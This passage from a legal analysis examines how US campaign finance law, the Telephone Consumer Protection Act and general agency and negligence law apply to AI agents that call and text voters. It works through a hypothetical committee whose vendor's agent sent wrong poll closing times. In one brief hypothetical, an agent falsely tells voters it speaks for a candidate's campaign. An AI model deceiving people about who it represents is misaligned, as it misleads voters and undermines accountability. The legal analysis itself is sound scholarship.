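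The best argument on the other side is that only 501 of the 10,000 calls have to resemble each other. If the calls fall into 19 or fewer kinds, at least one kind must contain more than 500. An agent with one candidate and one platform would struggle to find 20 materially different ways to ask for a vote, and even then it would probably use some far more than others. Calls from ordinary phone banks vary too, since callers respond to what voters tell them. About 90,000 of the Vitter calls were meant to find out voters' preferences, and they still counted.

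The postcard case is also weaker support than it looks. The FEC used its discretion to dismiss the complaint, partly to avoid intruding on individual volunteers. It never held that such cards don't need disclaimers. With an AI agent there are no volunteers to protect, and investigators could measure the overlap from the vendor's logs. In another case, the FEC's lawyers thought 680 postcards from a party event appeared to be covered, even though the volunteers could personalize the model language. The commissioners dismissed that case too and split evenly over the lawyers' analysis.

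If the agent opens every call with the same greeting, candidate and request, the calls probably qualify, whatever it says afterward. If it writes each call from scratch, the wording of the rule favors the committee, though its purpose favors disclosure. The sponsor's duty to identify itself therefore weakens as the agent tailors its arguments more, even though tailored arguments are the hardest for outsiders to notice and compare.

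### Text messages

The FEC's list of public communications, the category of messages that can require a disclaimer, includes phone banks and mass mailings but doesn't mention texts. In 2002 the FEC exempted texts under an exception for small items such as pens and bumper stickers, because a text could then hold only 160 characters. The FEC's sample notice for an outside group would take up 122 of those characters. Phones now handle much longer messages. The commissioners have since deadlocked over whether similar exceptions cover short internet ads.

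The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had a chance to decide whether political text messages need a disclaimer after an unsigned, 228-character text attacked Donna Shalala, a candidate for Congress in Florida, in August 2018. The complaint blamed a rival's campaign, whose manager had "liked" a Facebook page linked in the text. He swore that the campaign had nothing to do with it. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* said the text appeared to come from a super PAC, an outside group that can raise unlimited money, because the group had run a Facebook ad with the same language. The commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe the rival's campaign had broken the law (*MUR #7478*). They reached this result "regardless of whether" the text needed a disclaimer, so they left that question open (FEC, 2021).

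The following year, the FEC concluded in *AO 2022-20* (2022) that texts from Senator Maggie Hassan's campaign to supporters who had signed up for them were not public communications. It reasoned that political advertising typically means paying to reach someone else's audience through their platform, whereas Hassan's supporters had chosen to hear from her campaign.

This opinion doesn't cover an outreach agent, because the agent texts people who never signed up. A committee might still use its reasoning to argue that it chose its own recipients from the voter file and didn't use anyone else's audience. But senders also choose the recipients of phone calls and letters, and Congress explicitly listed phone banks and mass mailings. An unrequested text to a stranger is much more like a phone call than a newsletter.

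A cautious committee will include the disclaimer. For internet ads, the FEC allows a shortened version with a link if the full one would take up more than a quarter of the ad. *Political Messaging Priorities* (2025), from the political consultants' trade group AAPC, calls for similar rules that would let texts put disclaimers on a linked page. This would save space, but voters would have to tap a link from an unknown sender to find out who sent the text.

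States set their own rules for state and local races, such as the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in which an outside group used a Convos agent. These rules don't apply to messages solely about federal candidates. The Texas Ethics Commission says mass texts count as political advertising only if they involve spending beyond the basic cost of hardware, messaging software and bandwidth. An $80,000 contract with a vendor probably meets that test, while a home-built agent may not. California's FPPC, which enforces the state's campaign finance law, took a broader approach in older advice to a company planning to sell text message ads. It listed robocalls and electronic media ads among the messages that committees must label with a "paid for by" notice.

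### Free posts, volunteers and cheap agents

An agent can also post on social media or reply to other people's posts. Since March 2023, the FEC's internet rule has covered messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. In *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022), the FEC explained that it meant paid ads on media that a third party owns or controls, and that it wasn't otherwise changing what counts as political advertising. That explanation weakens the argument that the rule also covers paid texts because a voter's phone is another person's device.

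A disclaimer is required only if the fee is for placing the message, or for promoting it under the FEC's current guidance. One commenter wanted the cost of producing content to count even if the post was free, but the final rule doesn't include it. A committee could therefore pay a vendor $80,000 for an agent that argues with voters from ordinary social media accounts, and its posts would need no disclaimer. Paid influencers raise the same problem. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, complained in a petition that gaps in the disclaimer rules "effectively invite" the use of influencers for concealment.

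Federal law gives volunteers even more freedom, because their unpaid time isn't a contribution, however valuable it is. An unpaid person's use of computers, software or internet service for online political activity isn't a contribution either, even if she coordinates with a campaign. In the postcard case, the FEC thought this exemption probably covered much of what the organizers did, though it classed contact by text message as a non-internet activity. The exemption also extends to companies that are wholly owned by individuals, operate mainly online and earn little from anything else. But it is limited to internet activity, so it probably wouldn't cover a vendor's calls and texts. If a vendor provides those to a candidate free or at a discount, the value of the gift is generally a contribution, and corporations may not contribute to candidates.

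These exemptions made sense when one unpaid person could reach only a limited number of voters. A volunteer with an AI agent can now reach as many voters as a call center, but the reporting rules still count only what she spends. A person acting alone must report spending on messages that urge a vote once it exceeds $250 for an election in a year. At one cent per message, $250 would pay for 25,000 messages. The disclaimer threshold for phone banks is based on the number of calls instead of dollars, so someone who spends $5 on 501 similar calls for a candidate must still include a disclaimer.

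Even when spending is high enough to report, the reports reveal little about what an agent did. The committee in the worked case would report paying a vendor $80,000, but the public couldn't learn from this whom the agent contacted or what it said.

### Working with the candidate

An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate, made without cooperation from that candidate or a party. The law does not limit the amount. If the spender cooperates with the candidate, the spending can count as a contribution. A political action committee can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so $80,000 spent on an AI agent would be 16 times the limit if it counted as a contribution.

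The FEC decides whether a message was coordinated by looking at who paid for it, what it contains and how the payer dealt with the candidate. The message must also be a public communication or a type of broadcast ad. A committee that showed its 10,000 AI calls were too varied to be a phone bank could therefore leave out the disclaimer. It could also have a strong argument that it can plan the calls with the candidate without the contribution limits applying.

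In 2024 the FEC told Texas Majority PAC, a state political committee, that it could consult federal candidates about a paid door-to-door program without making a coordinated communication. JD Supra explains that the canvassers used no intermediary, such as a TV station, to reach an audience. The FEC also relied on the fact that canvassing "involves individual people talking face-to-face with voters", as quoted in Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025). An AI agent also holds individual conversations, but they are with a machine and not face to face. Phone-banking remains a public communication, according to Holtzman Vogel's *In Compliance December 2024 Round Up* (2024), and an AI agent that makes phone calls looks more like a phone bank than a canvasser.

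Under the same opinion, the data that canvassers collect is something of value, so giving it to a candidate for free is a contribution. Outreach agents log what each voter cares about, and an outside committee that gives those logs to a candidate has given her something she would otherwise have to pay for.

The canvassing opinion may not last. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) sued the FEC over it in May, arguing that the statute treats all coordinated spending as a contribution. The Republican National Committee (RNC, 2026) asked in July to join the case. Meanwhile, on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties can spend in coordination with their candidates.

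### Pretending to speak for someone else

Federal law also bans two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation. Candidates, and people or organizations working for them, may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. And nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. In September 2024, the FEC (2024) declined to write new regulations on AI in campaign ads. Instead, the FEC explained in an interpretive rule, which created no new offense, that the existing bans apply to the use of any technology, including AI.

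Both bans concern false claims about who is speaking, so neither covers a false closing time. They could matter if a voter asks an outside group's agent whether it is calling from the candidate's campaign and the agent says yes. If the agent asks only for her vote, neither ban applies to the group. If it also asks for a donation, the ban on deceptive fundraising might apply, but only if someone intended to deceive her.

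Commissioners can set a high bar for proving intent to defraud. Campaign for a Conservative Majority, an outside group, made fundraising robocalls that opened with a recording of Donald Trump saying, "Hi, this is Donald Trump." The FEC's lawyers recommended pursuing the group for fraud. Two Republican commissioners, Trainor and Dickerson, refused, explaining in their *Statement of Reasons* that the calls named the group and never claimed that Trump had authorized them. They also rejected a charge that the calls lacked disclaimers, because the group said the disclaimers came at the end and the recordings cut off before then.

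Under this approach, a single false answer from an AI agent would be hard to punish. The case would be stronger if the committee had read the logs, seen the agent repeatedly claim to represent the candidate, and left it running. An honest disclaimer at the start would count in the committee's favor, though it can't excuse a message designed to mislead.

Intent also affects the penalties for other violations. A "knowing and willful" violation, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was illegal, carries higher civil fines and can lead to criminal prosecution by the Justice Department. A committee whose AI agent omits the disclaimer by mistake has committed a civil violation, but not normally a crime.

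### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC needs a quorum of four commissioners to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It has lacked one since May 1, 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), including throughout the 2026 midterm campaign. The FEC had two commissioners when its chair wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026) that it should ideally have six but would accept four.

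President Trump nominated two more FEC commissioners in February, but a Senate committee didn't advance them until December, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate expected to vote on December 7. By then the FEC had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026) in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*.

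The law stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC can enforce it once a quorum returns and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In the meantime, FEC staff kept publishing finance reports and flagging missing data. Criminal cases require a knowing and willful violation, so a committee could have been prosecuted in 2026 for deliberately hiding its role, but it faced little risk if its agent carelessly left out the disclaimer, at least until the FEC could act again.

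The lack of a quorum also hurt committees that wanted to follow the law, because the FEC couldn't issue an advisory opinion on whether individually generated calls are "substantially similar".

Enforcement will be slow even with a quorum. The case about the Shalala text took almost three years, and the postcard case took nearly four. Every enforcement action needs four votes, which on a full commission means support from both parties, and the commissioners often split. The agency has also lost many experienced staff. A complainant can sue the FEC for failing to act and, if the FEC defies the court's order, can sue the alleged violator directly. But a court is unlikely to finish before the election.

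### The committee and the person at home

If the worked case concerns a race for Congress, the messages should name the committee because it paid for them. If the committee acted independently of any candidate, the messages must also say that no candidate authorized them. The 10,000 calls probably need this notice, and the 40,000 texts may need it too. The vendor and the developer don't owe voters a notice of their own, even if the vendor's software left out the committee's. At most, the committee could try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

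A language model that has to produce the disclaimer in every conversation will sometimes omit or reword it. The committee can easily reduce this risk by using ordinary software to add a fixed notice at the start, before the voter has a chance to hang up. Federal disclaimer rules don't require the notice to mention AI, though some states have separate laws on AI disclosure.

Sending voters the 600 wrong closing times did not violate any of these disclosure rules. A message with a compliant disclaimer can still cause a voter to arrive at the polls too late, although the disclaimer tells her whom to complain to.

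In the variant, the person at home isn't a political committee, because a committee has to be a group. They must include a disclaimer if the agent makes more than 500 similar calls within 30 days urging people to vote for a candidate, and forgetting about the agent isn't a defense. Emails and free posts don't need a disclaimer, and whether texts do is as unclear as it is for the committee. The person has to report the spending only if it exceeds $250. Without a report, anyone trying to trace the messages would have no public records to help them. In the Shalala case, the FEC had the text, its links and a matching Facebook ad, but still made no finding about who sent the text.

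## Robocall and text message law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on robocalls, governs whether a political robocall is allowed, while campaign finance law governs the notice that goes with a political message. The TCPA applies to every election, from Congress down to the school board, and has no spending threshold. People who get an unlawful call can sue without waiting for an agency to act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules and can issue fines.

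### Mobile phones and landlines

The TCPA (codified as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*) restricts automatic dialers and any "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers may not use either one to call a mobile phone without the recipient's "prior express consent", except in an emergency. For home landlines, the consent rule covers only artificial and prerecorded voices, and the FCC may exempt calls that have no commercial purpose.

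The FCC has used that power, so a campaign can play a recording to a landline without asking first, up to three times in 30 days for the same home. The message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and it must include a phone number or address. Within two seconds of the identification, the call must offer an automatic way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key. If the recipient opts out, the system must add the number to a do-not-call list and hang up. An AI agent that starts with small talk could break these timing rules, so a vendor would be wise to put the identification and the opt-out in a fixed opening.

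This exemption helps campaigns less each year, because most American adults now live in homes without a landline. There is no political exemption for mobile phones. The political consultants' trade group argued that the mobile ban violated free speech. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception for collecting government debts but left the ban itself in place.

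Political callers don't need consent in writing. That requirement applies to telemarketing, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains. A supporter who gives a campaign her number at a rally has probably agreed to hear from it, but a voter whose number came from a commercial data firm has given that campaign no consent.

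An agent that picks its own recipients makes this problem worse. A staffer can limit a call list to people who signed up, but an agent told to persuade undecided voters has a strong reason to contact people who didn't, since most people who sign up with a campaign have already decided how to vote.

Voters can also withdraw their consent by any reasonable method, and callers have ten business days to comply, according to Kelley Drye's *Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates* (2026). In September 2026 the FCC published a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), that would instead let callers name one exclusive method. Banks and other businesses had complained about the cost of recognizing requests in unusual wording. A company selling an AI agent has little basis for that complaint, since its product is designed to understand ordinary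 language.

### Why an AI voice is "artificial"

The statute doesn't define an artificial voice, and in 1991 Congress wasn't thinking of software that can hold a conversation. In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial (FCC, 2024) because, JD Supra reports, "a person is not speaking them". The ruling covers an agent even if it listens and responds as a person would. Inside Global Tech adds that the rule still applies when a live person controls the voice, so a volunteer who typed sentences for a synthetic voice to read would need consent too.

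Robocalls with AI voices are still lawful with consent or under an exemption, so the FCC overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made them illegal. The law firm Cooley doubted in *FCC* that the ruling would stop people from faking voices in political campaigns, because the TCPA exempts so many noncommercial calls. That worry is fair for landlines, but the noncommercial exemption doesn't cover calls to mobile phones.

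Cooley also notes that the FCC was interpreting its existing rules instead of writing new ones, which let the ruling take effect at once. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. They must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

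The core of the AI voice ruling would probably survive this, because a voice that nobody is speaking is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, regardless of the FCC's view. The volunteer who types each sentence is a harder case, because a court could treat the synthetic voice as her own means of speaking, much like a speech device for someone who can't talk.

The rule for mobile phones could also change. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI voices, without consent. The FCC invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group said the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make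 polls more accurate. Commissioner Ana Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

On October 20, two weeks before the midterms, EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that the FCC had no plans to issue an order. Even if the FCC agreed later, the statute lets it exempt mobile calls from the ban only if they cost the recipient nothing, and any exemption must cap the number of calls per person.

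### Why texts are different

The AI voice ruling doesn't apply to text messages, however human the writing seems, because they have no voice. Text messages need consent under the TCPA only if they are sent with an autodialer, which the statute defines as equipment that can store or generate phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

Until 2021, courts disagreed about whether a system counted as an autodialer if it texted automatically from a stored list. Noah Duguid had sued Facebook for repeatedly texting him login alerts, although he said he had no Facebook account. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. It held that a system is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Facebook's system didn't qualify because it sent alerts to numbers that people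 had linked to accounts.

Outreach agents usually work from the voter file, which lists particular people's numbers. An agent may choose among those numbers unpredictably, but choosing from a list isn't the same as generating numbers. Oddly, the TCPA therefore treats a machine that dials at random more strictly than one that analyzes each voter before selecting whom to text.

A plaintiff could also argue that the definition covers an agent that can write and run its own code, because the definition refers to equipment's "capacity" and such an agent could easily generate random phone numbers. But so could any smartphone with the right app, and in 2018 a federal appeals court rejected an FCC interpretation of "capacity" for that reason. The argument would be much stronger if an agent had actually run out of voters' numbers and started generating random ones.

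Before *Duguid*, campaigns relied on peer-to-peer texting, in which a volunteer presses "send" for each message. The FCC ruled in 2020 that a platform isn't an autodialer if a person has to dial each number manually, even if the platform sends huge volumes of texts. An agent that sends its own texts can't use that ruling, but it shouldn't need to, because *Duguid* limits autodialers to systems that use a random or sequential number generator. Joe Shields, who filed a petition with the FCC in May 2026, wants the agency to treat a platform as an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" to click the button. That practice did evade the old rule, but it is hard to see how the FCC could grant the petition without contradicting *Duguid*, since clicking a button doesn't generate phone numbers.

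Texts may not count as "calls". The FCC has long treated them as calls, and its September 2026 draft order still counts autodialed texts as robocalls. But since *McLaughlin*, courts have been free to disagree, and some have. In a December 2025 case, a man said that the fashion company Hugo Boss had sent him 289 texts. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the judge thought that texts were not "telephone calls" in the ordinary sense, partly because they didn't exist in 1991. An earlier appeals court decision required him to treat them as calls anyway, but he let the company appeal.

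That case concerned the TCPA's telemarketing rules, which don't cover political messages. But the autodialer ban also refers to a "call", so by the same argument, it might not cover texts.

| Contact with a voter | Does the TCPA require consent? |
|---|---|
| AI voice call to a mobile phone | Yes |
| AI voice call to a landline | No, if the call is political and meets the conditions on identification, opt-out and frequency |
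| AI-written text to a number from the voter file | Probably not |
| Text from a system that generates random numbers | Yes, if a text is a call |
| Call from a live volunteer who dials by hand | No |

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules that would treat AI texts and calls more alike. Its proposed definition of an "AI-generated call", quoted in the National Law Review, included technology that produces "voice or text content". According to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), callers asking for consent would have to disclose that they might use AI. This requirement would cover artificial-voice calls and autodialed texts, so it would not apply to most texts sent to numbers from a voter list. The comment period ended in October 2024, and by late 2026 there was no sign that the FCC had adopted or withdrawn the proposal.

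A voter who replies "stop" to an AI text may therefore have no right under the TCPA to block further messages. Campaigns usually honor the request anyway because phone carriers require it.

### Who counts as the caller

The TCPA makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" certain calls but defines neither word. The missing definitions didn't matter much when a caller was a person with a phone. In the worked case, the committee wanted the calls, the vendor's system placed them, and software selected the recipients.

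In 2013, after telemarketers had made unlawful calls to sell Dish Network's satellite TV, the FCC issued its main ruling on who initiates a call. A company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place" it. A minor role in the chain of events that led to the call is not enough. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quotes the ruling at length in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), its decision on the fake Biden robocall.

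By that definition, Dish wouldn't have initiated calls that its telemarketers made. But the FCC added that a seller can be vicariously liable for them, by any of three routes:

- **Agency:** the telemarketer agreed to act for the seller and under its control.
- **Apparent authority:** the seller gave outsiders good reason to believe that the telemarketer was acting for it.
- **Ratification:** the seller found out about the calls and accepted the benefits anyway.

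The ruling was about sellers, but it rests on general principles of agency law, which apply to campaigns too.

In 2015 the FCC widened the definition of a caller to include someone who doesn't physically place a call but is "so involved" in placing it that they count as having initiated it. The FCC looks at all the circumstances, including whether a company that runs a calling platform knowingly let clients use it for unlawful purposes.

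The FCC has decided who counts as the sender for two apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts. TextMe's users chose whom to invite and pressed a button to send the invitations, so the FCC treated the users as the senders. The FCC treated Glide as the sender because the app automatically texted everyone in a user's contact list, giving the user little or no control.

The vendor in the worked case resembles Glide. The committee set a goal, but the vendor's software chose the voters, wrote the words and dialed the numbers. If committee staff had picked 10,000 names and pressed "start", the committee would look more like one of TextMe's users, and the vendor could argue that it only supplied a tool. Under these tests, giving the software more freedom moves the vendor closer to being the caller, because the agent's choices are part of the service the vendor sells.

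The committee is still likely to be vicariously liable. It hired the vendor, told it what to achieve and could have stopped the calls at any time. A court would ask how much control the contract gave the committee. If the calls carry a proper disclaimer, apparent authority is easier to show than usual, because each call opens with the committee's name. If the committee read a report showing thousands of AI calls to mobile phones and let them continue, it probably ratified them.

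The vendor is a company and can be a legal agent, so the committee is responsible for the vendor, and the vendor is responsible for its own system. The software does not have to be treated as a legal agent.

The developer has the best defense. It trained a model that somebody else connected to a phone line, which sounds like the minor role that the FCC excluded in 2013, and it cannot know which voters consented. Its defense would be weaker if it also sold the calling service and kept serving a customer after complaints. The New Hampshire court quotes a Wisconsin judge who wrote that a provider of automatic dialing "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". It also cites a Florida case in which a telecom company kept connecting fraudulent calls after receiving about 250 notices of such calls on its network.

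A developer's ban on campaign calls, like OpenAI's, is evidence that the developer didn't knowingly allow them. But if the developer learns that a vendor is ignoring the ban and does nothing, the ban also shows that the developer understood the problem.

Since *McLaughlin*, courts don't have to accept these FCC tests either. Vicarious liability will probably survive, because agency law is much older than the FCC and the Supreme Court saw no reason to question the 2013 ruling on this point in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016). Courts are more likely to reject the "so involved" test, since a judge might decide that only the company whose equipment dialed the number "made" the call. In the worked case, the vendor would still have made the call, but platforms and developers would face less risk of liability.

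### What 10,000 calls could cost

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or her actual financial loss, whichever is greater. If the defendant broke the law "willfully or knowingly", the judge may award up to three times as much. Suppose that all 10,000 calls in the worked case went to mobile phones and nobody had consented:

- 10,000 calls × $500 = $5 million
- 10,000 calls × $1,500 = $15 million

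Damages for 160 calls would equal the $80,000 the committee paid the vendor. If 3,000 of the calls had gone to landlines and met the conditions for political calls, the basic damages would fall to $3.5 million. The 40,000 texts probably add nothing, but they would add $20 million if they counted as autodialed calls. Few people would sue over a single call, but a class action can combine thousands of claims.

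The vendor owes the basic $500 per call regardless of what it knew or intended. If it had told its agent to call only landlines and the agent called mobile phones anyway, it would still owe $500 for each of those calls. Knowledge matters only for the larger award, and the vendor's staff can have that knowledge even though software can't. The staff knew that the voice was synthetic. If they also knew that the agent was calling mobile numbers from a purchased file, a judge could consider tripling the damages, even if they didn't know the name of each voter the agent chose.

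The TCPA protects people from unwanted calls but does very little about false ones, so these sums don't depend on whether the calls were accurate. A voter who heard the correct poll closing time in an unlawful call can claim as much as one who heard the wrong time, while a voter who got the wrong time by text can probably claim nothing.

The FCC can fine callers too, and its fines can be much larger. In 2020 two right-wing activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were behind recorded calls that falsely warned voters that voting by mail was dangerous. ABC News reports that the calls reached tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas. The FCC later fined the two men and their company about $5.1 million for 1,141 calls to mobile phones without consent, or $4,500 per call. At that rate, the fine in the worked case would be $45 million.

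In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 on June 4, 2026, that the FCC may issue fines without a jury, but only because the fines aren't binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), if the recipient refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case again before a jury, with no deference to the FCC's findings. In the meantime, the fine earns no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the recipient in other proceedings.

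The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay FCC fines and wait for a trial. A small committee would have even less reason to pay early than a phone company, which has to deal with the FCC for years afterward. The committee may have closed by the time the Justice Department decides whether to sue. The FCC must also give notice of a proposed fine within a year of the violation, or within four years if the violation was intentional.

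Private lawsuits avoid these obstacles, but voters can't collect $5 million from a committee that has no money. Their lawyers would then turn to the vendor, which is more likely to have money or insurance.

### The agent at home

In the variant, the person who started the agent at home is the caller, because there is no vendor in between. The TCPA applies to "any person", starting with the first call. If the agent placed 40 AI voice calls a day to mobile phones for six weeks, it would make 1,680 calls, and the person could owe $840,000, or $500 per call. Forgetting about the agent is no defense. It might persuade a judge not to triple the damages, although the person knew on the first day what the agent was for.

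The person would also be easier to find than under campaign finance law, because phone companies keep records of where calls enter the network. Cooley describes how the FCC, New Hampshire's attorney general and industry groups traced the fake Biden calls back to the company that had carried them. Texting numbers from the voter file probably wouldn't break the TCPA, so the person could avoid most of this risk by having the agent send only such texts.

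## Liability of campaigns, vendors and developers under general law

A false text message sent to a number from the voter file may break neither the robocall law nor the campaign finance rules. A voter who relied on it then has to turn to general law, the rules on agency, negligence, defective products and contracts that apply to businesses as well as campaigns. In the United States, judges developed most of these rules in cases unrelated to elections.

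### Tool, employee or contractor

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the best-known summary of agency law. Judges often follow it, though it isn't law itself. According to one of its comments, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can't be anyone's agent in the legal sense. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its user nor its designer expected, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

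The drafters were describing the law "at present" in 2006, when no program could hold a conversation about housing policy. Courts could instead come to treat an AI agent like an employee or an independent contractor, with different results for the committee in the worked case.

| If the law treated the AI agent as | The committee would be liable | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | If the committee was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it | The voter has to find a human mistake |
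| An employee | If the agent did something that would be a wrong in a human employee, however careful the committee was | Courts need a standard for judging software's conduct |
| An independent contractor | Only in special cases, such as careless hiring | Contractors normally pay for their own wrongs, and software has no money |

Misled voters would do best if the AI counted as an employee, because the campaign committee couldn't avoid liability by proving it had been careful. They would do worst if it counted as a contractor. A homeowner usually isn't liable if a roofer she hired drops a tile on a passerby. The passerby can still sue the roofer, but misled voters couldn't collect damages from a language model.

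Unlike its software, the vendor can be an agent or a contractor. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) sets out the Restatement's four elements of agency: the principal agrees that the agent will act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the agent consents or simply does the work. Only control is in doubt, because the committee can't inspect the vendor's model or follow thousands of conversations as they happen. But a right of control is enough, even if nobody exercises it, and the committee could cancel the contract, change the settings, audit the texts or overrule the choice of recipients. A clause calling the vendor an independent contractor wouldn't settle whether it is an agent.

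The committee may also be liable under apparent authority, as it may be for the vendor's calls. Under the Restatement, this liability covers an agent's wrongful false statements, even if the agent is not an employee.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt explains why the usual ways of managing agents work poorly on software. Clients use incentives, monitoring and penalties to manage agents who know more than they do and may not be loyal. But an AI agent has no salary to lose, and it can finish thousands of conversations before a supervisor has read one. Kolt therefore wants agents' actions made visible and liability rules for the people behind them. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that an AI agent, unlike a lawyer or a literary agent, comes with instructions from a third party, its developer. If the agent answers questions about polling hours because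 its developer trained it to be helpful, and the committee never told it not to, both contributed to the answer.

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring tool

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterward. The airline then refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, recounts that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defense and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The tribunal member wrote that it made "no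 difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes the airline as bound by the chatbot's promise. The tribunal actually found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Negligent misrepresentation fits the wrong closing times better, since the committee made no promise about when the polls would close. The committee would probably say, as Air Canada did, that voters could have checked the official website. The tribunal hears small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts, including American ones. Moffatt's financial loss was also easy to calculate.

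The leading American case is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The main federal law against job discrimination covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

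In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this part of the case go ahead. She reasoned that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out older workers would not be an agent.

No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and another disability claim, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 the company asked her to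 break up the age group and to refuse to certify broader classes, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Chang turns Lin's reasoning into a general test. A vendor is an agent if its client has handed over a decision that the client used to make, and a supplier of tools if the client still decides. If recruiters can overrule the software but almost never do, Chang treats the vendor as making the decision. The vendor in the worked case would count as an agent under this test, because its software chose the voters and the words. A staffer who approved thousands of texts without reading them wouldn't change that. A developer that only publishes its model for download would not be an agent, because the campaign never delegated anything to it.

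But Mobley's argument depends on a statute that makes agents liable alongside employers. Under the many laws without such a clause, a vendor's status as an agent matters mainly for whether the committee is liable for the vendor's actions. Voters can sue the vendor for its own negligence whether or not it is an agent.

### Carelessness is easier to prove than harm

To win a negligence case, a voter has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a kind of harm the law recognizes.

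The lack of care is the easy part. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Reading all 40,000 texts before they went out would have cost about $3,300. If 400 of the 600 wrong closing times were in texts, the review would have cost about $8 per error caught. Skipping it was therefore careless if a wrong closing time costs the average voter more than $8. The committee couldn't have known the number of errors in advance, but it could have estimated it by asking the agent a hundred questions about voting. A filter that answers every such question with a link to the election office would cost even less, and it would also protect people who got calls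 if it gave them the office's phone number.

Each party could have been careless in a different way. The committee deployed an untested agent and didn't read its logs. The vendor designed a service without a filter. A plaintiff would have to argue that the developer was careless in training a model that states guesses as facts, or in failing to warn its customers.

In a 2025 case of that last kind, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had written the prompt and recognized within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Voters who hear from an outreach agent didn't choose to consult a chatbot and may see no warning. That makes the committee and the vendor look more at fault than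 OpenAI did, but the developer may be able to defend itself by pointing out that it warned the vendor.

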